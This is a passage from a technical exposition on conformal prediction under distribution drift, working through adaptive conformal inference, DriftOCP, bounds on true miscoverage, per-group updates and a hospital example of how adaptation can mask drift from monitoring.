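We can't tell from the real records how many of these alarms were false, because nobody knows when the records' distributions changed. Han and colleagues call the records clean, meaning only that they had not corrupted the labels. They also tried a CUSUM detector calibrated to allow for dependence in the first 6,000 scores. It raised an alarm in every run on four of the records and in none on the fifth, which suggests that some of the alarms reflect real change. The 180 runs are far from independent, since they reuse the same five records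 with different models, settings and random seeds.

Other monitors did no better without a correction for dependence. WATCH raised an alarm in all 180 runs, and in 141 of them it did so before it had begun to reweight the data.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Instead of testing for drift, a predictor can adjust to its own misses. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, replaces the fixed miscoverage level α with a working level α_t that changes after every label. It starts at α₁ = α and follows the rule

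α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − Z_t),

where Z_t is 1 if the set missed and 0 if it did not, and γ is a learning rate. With a 90% target and γ = 0.01, every hit raises the working level by 0.1 percentage points, which makes the next set slightly smaller or leaves it unchanged. Every miss lowers the level by 0.9 points, which has the opposite effect. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss.

If the level falls to zero or below, the set contains every label. If it reaches 1, the set is empty. These two rules are enough to prove a guarantee. Adding up the updates over T cases gives

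α_{T+1} − α = γ(αT − number of misses).

The level can't escape far in either direction, because a set with every label always produces a hit and an empty set always produces a miss. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and dividing by γT gives

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α, 1 − α) + γ)/(γT).

Fang (2026) notes in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* that this bound, due to Gibbs and Candès, holds for every possible sequence of data. It therefore covers any kind of drift or dependence. In the hospital, with γ = 0.01 and 10,400 labels a year, the share of misses over the first year would be within 0.9 percentage points of 10%.

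After the clinic takeover, 22% of sets would miss at the old threshold, so the working level would at first fall by an average of 0.12 points per label. The sets would start to grow within days, even if no one had detected or diagnosed the drift.

#### What long-run coverage leaves open

A predictor can meet the long-run guarantee without using any data. If it returns every label nine times out of ten and no label the tenth time, its sets cover 90% of cases but give the doctor no information. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, use sets of this kind to show that a predictor can have perfect long-run coverage but poor coverage at every step.

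ACI behaves almost like this if the learning rate is extremely high. With γ = 10, a hit raises the working level by 1 and a miss lowers it by 9. Suppose the level is 0.1 and the set is a hit. The level rises to 1.1, so the next set is empty and misses. The level then drops to −7.9, and the next eight sets contain every label before the level returns to 0.1. If the set at 0.1 is a miss instead, nine full sets follow. Either way, every cycle of ten patients has exactly one miss, whatever the model and the data. Sensible learning rates avoid this behaviour, but the guarantee holds in both cases.

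The guarantee also says nothing about groups. In the hospital's third drift, overall coverage stays at 90% while group B's coverage falls. At a working level of 10%, the average update is

0.90 × 0.1 − 0.10 × 0.9 = 0 percentage points

both before and after the drift. If the changes in the two groups also cancel at nearby thresholds, the working level behaves exactly as it would without drift, and group B gets no help.

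The new strain lowers overall coverage to 87%, and ACI responds by enlarging the prediction sets, but this may help the wrong patients. Out of 1,000 patients, group A now has 63 misses and group B has 67. To return to 100 misses in total, the larger sets have to prevent 30, and all 30 could be in group A.

### Judging coverage at every step

Liang and colleagues replace the long-run average with a stricter measure. At each time t, they take the probability that the next set will contain the true label, given all the data so far, and measure its distance from the target. The sum of these distances over T steps is the regret. Shortfalls can offset excesses in long-run coverage, but both add to the regret. The predictor that returns everything or nothing is 10 points above target nine times out of ten and 90 points below it the tenth time, so its average distance is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 18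 points.

Their method, DriftOCP, combines ordinary calibration with a drift detector:

1. Divide time into rounds of 3, 9, 27, 81 cases and so on. In each round, use one threshold, calibrated on the scores from the previous round.
2. After each label, look at every stretch of the current round that ends with that label. Compare the number of hits with the number expected at the target coverage, and divide the difference by the square root of the length of the stretch.
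3. If the result exceeds a set level for any stretch, declare drift and start again with a round of three cases.

Checking every stretch matters when coverage swings above and below the target, because the deviations may cancel over the whole round but not over part of it.

The theory assumes independent cases, continuous score distributions and score functions that come from separate data. The distribution may change at any time and by any amount. If it changes abruptly N times, the regret is at most of order √((N + 1)T), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average distance from the target shrinks like √((N + 1)/T). For gradual drift, the regret is of order √T + K^(1/3) T^(2/3), where K is the sum of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances between successive score distributions. Liang and colleagues prove that no method of this type can achieve a better rate. If the scores keep drifting at a steady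 pace, K grows in proportion to T and the bound on the average distance no longer shrinks.

In simulations with 10,000 cases, ACI with a high learning rate adapted quickly but had unstable thresholds even without drift, while lower rates were stable but slow. The best rate depended on the kind of drift. In each setting, DriftOCP did about as well as ACI with the best rate chosen afterwards.

Those simulations used an alarm level of 4, much lower than the 24√(ln 4τ) that the theorem requires, where τ is the time at which the round began. With a 90% target and the theorem's level, the detector couldn't raise an alarm in the first 17,000 cases even if every set missed. Until then, the method could adapt only through its scheduled recalibration. Even at a level of 4, the detector would need about (4/0.12)² ≈ 1,100 labels, or more than five weeks, to raise an alarm after the clinic takeover.

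A second version lets the model learn as the data arrive. It also requires that the distribution of the outcome given the input be smooth, and that replacing one of m training examples change any prediction by at most a constant divided by m. Both versions assume independence, so their guarantees don't cover overlapping forecasts. Both also track overall coverage, so the hospital's third drift doesn't add to the regret and the detector can't find it.

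### Bounds on true miscoverage

Fang drops the assumption of independence and controls true miscoverage, the probability that a set misses given everything known when the predictor issued it. ACI's guarantee is about the misses that actually occur, which depend partly on luck.

Without assumptions about the data, no method that always returns finite intervals can keep this probability below 10% at every step. The method must output its interval before the outcome arrives, and for any finite interval, some process could have produced the same past data and still almost certainly put the next outcome far outside it. The average miss rate over many steps is a more realistic target, because one miss barely changes it.

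Fang modifies ACI so that it acts on a pessimistic count of misses. The count is the observed number plus a margin, chosen so that with high probability the total is at least the sum of the true miss probabilities at all times at once. A further buffer leaves room for the next set to miss. The new working level is

α + γ(αt − pessimistic count − buffer).

When this value is zero or less, the method returns an infinite interval. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average true miscoverage since the start never exceeds α, under any drift and any dependence. The method needs each outcome before it makes the next prediction, so it doesn't directly apply to forecasts whose labels overlap.

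Fang tested the method on simulated time series with a 5% miscoverage target and δ = 0.05. The distribution changed after 4,000 and 7,000 of the 10,000 steps. For each method, the table gives the highest running average of true miscoverage in a typical run.

| Method | Highest average miscoverage | Infinite intervals before the first change | Infinite intervals after the second change | Median width of finite intervals after the second change |
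|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction with recent data | 7.9% | 0% | 0% | 13.2 |
| ACI | 5.9% | 0% | 2% | 14.8 |
| Fang's method | 3.9% | 16% | 3% | 15.1 |

The new method's finite intervals were only slightly wider than ACI's. Most of its disadvantage came at the start, because with the margin in the table it can't produce a finite interval until about step 310. For the hospital's 90% target, the wait would be about 155 patients at the same δ.

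A running average over several years can hide a bad month, so Fang also gives a version for recent periods. When the window covered the latest half of the record, the share of infinite intervals fell from 46% before the first change to 7% after the second. With a fixed window of 500 steps, 96% of intervals were infinite, so a guarantee for every recent window of fixed length is possible in principle but useless here.

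Both versions average over all patients, so neither would respond to the hospital's third drift.

### Separate updates for each group

A simple way to protect group B is to give each group its own working level and update it only with that group's labels. The proof for ACI then applies within each group, still without assumptions about the data, but T is now the number of labels from that group. Group B supplies about 1,040 labels a year. With γ = 0.01, the bound on its first-year deviation from the target is 8.8 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the whole hospital. Raising γ to 0.05 reduces the bound to 1.8 points, but each miss then lowers the working level by 4.5 points, so the sets vary much more from patient to patient.

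Separate levels for each group conflict when a patient belongs to several groups. Bastani and colleagues' 2022 method handles overlapping groups chosen in advance, even if an adversary picks the data. It also requires the right coverage among cases that received roughly the same threshold. This rules out alternating between full and empty sets, since the full sets would have 100% coverage and the empty ones none. But as Liang and colleagues point out, the guarantee concerns observed frequencies, not the probability that the next set will be correct. A group could still have poor coverage for a while after a change.

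### Drift hidden by adaptation

A predictor that adjusts to drift also removes the evidence of it. Han and colleagues showed this by shifting all the labels in their five records up or down by about one standard deviation, starting 60% of the way through the test period. On the four records other than weather, the adapter's average score was 1.6 to 5.5 times its pre-shift level over the next 96 steps, and 0.2 to 1.2 times that level over the following 96. The errors of the original, frozen model stayed 14 to 17 times as high as before the shift for at least 2,000 steps.

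A monitor that keeps only every 96th score, to avoid the overlap, gets at most one high score from the adapter before the evidence disappears. Within 960 steps of the change, a detector that restarts its bets raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs on the frozen model's errors and in none on the adapter's. With a change three times as large, it raised an alarm in all 45 runs on the frozen model's errors and still in none on the adapter's. It raised no alarm in the same period when the labels had not changed, but its formal guarantee doesn't hold for these errors because they are dependent.

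The adapter in this study corrects single-valued forecasts, but ACI's updates create the same problem for prediction sets. Suppose drift forces the working level down from 10% to 4%, with γ = 0.01. By the formula for the sum of the updates, this takes only 0.06/0.01 = 6 more misses than expected. In a week with 200 labels, the number of misses varies by about four from chance alone, so counting ACI's misses would probably not reveal the drift. The working level is a better signal because without drift it varies by about 2 points around 10%, so weeks spent near 4% would stand out. The hospital could also keep computing sets with the original threshold, without showing them to doctors, and monitor their misses by group. This would reveal the third drift, which doesn't show up in the working level.

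Whether adaptation is worth this loss of visibility depends on how much it improves the forecasts. After the artificial change, with feedback that would be available in practice, the adapter's error was 0.16 to 0.73 times the frozen model's on the four records other than weather, but 2 to 323 times the frozen model's on weather. Without an artificial change, the adapter did worse than the frozen model in 29 of 30 comparisons with realistic feedback. This is partly a weakness of the particular adapter, since another method, ORCA, improved the forecasts for all 12 combinations of model and record that didn't involve weather.

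A team can run the frozen model alongside the adapter, predicting with one and monitoring with the other, but it still has to decide how to respond to an alarm. Han and colleagues tried switching to the frozen model's forecasts for 480 steps after each alarm. When a temporary block of corrupted labels caused the alarm, switching cut the error by about a third compared with leaving the adapter alone. When the change was real and lasting, switching made the error 2 to 6.7 times as large, depending on how soon labels arrived. The alarm was the same in both cases, so someone has to check whether the new labels are correct before deciding which model to use.
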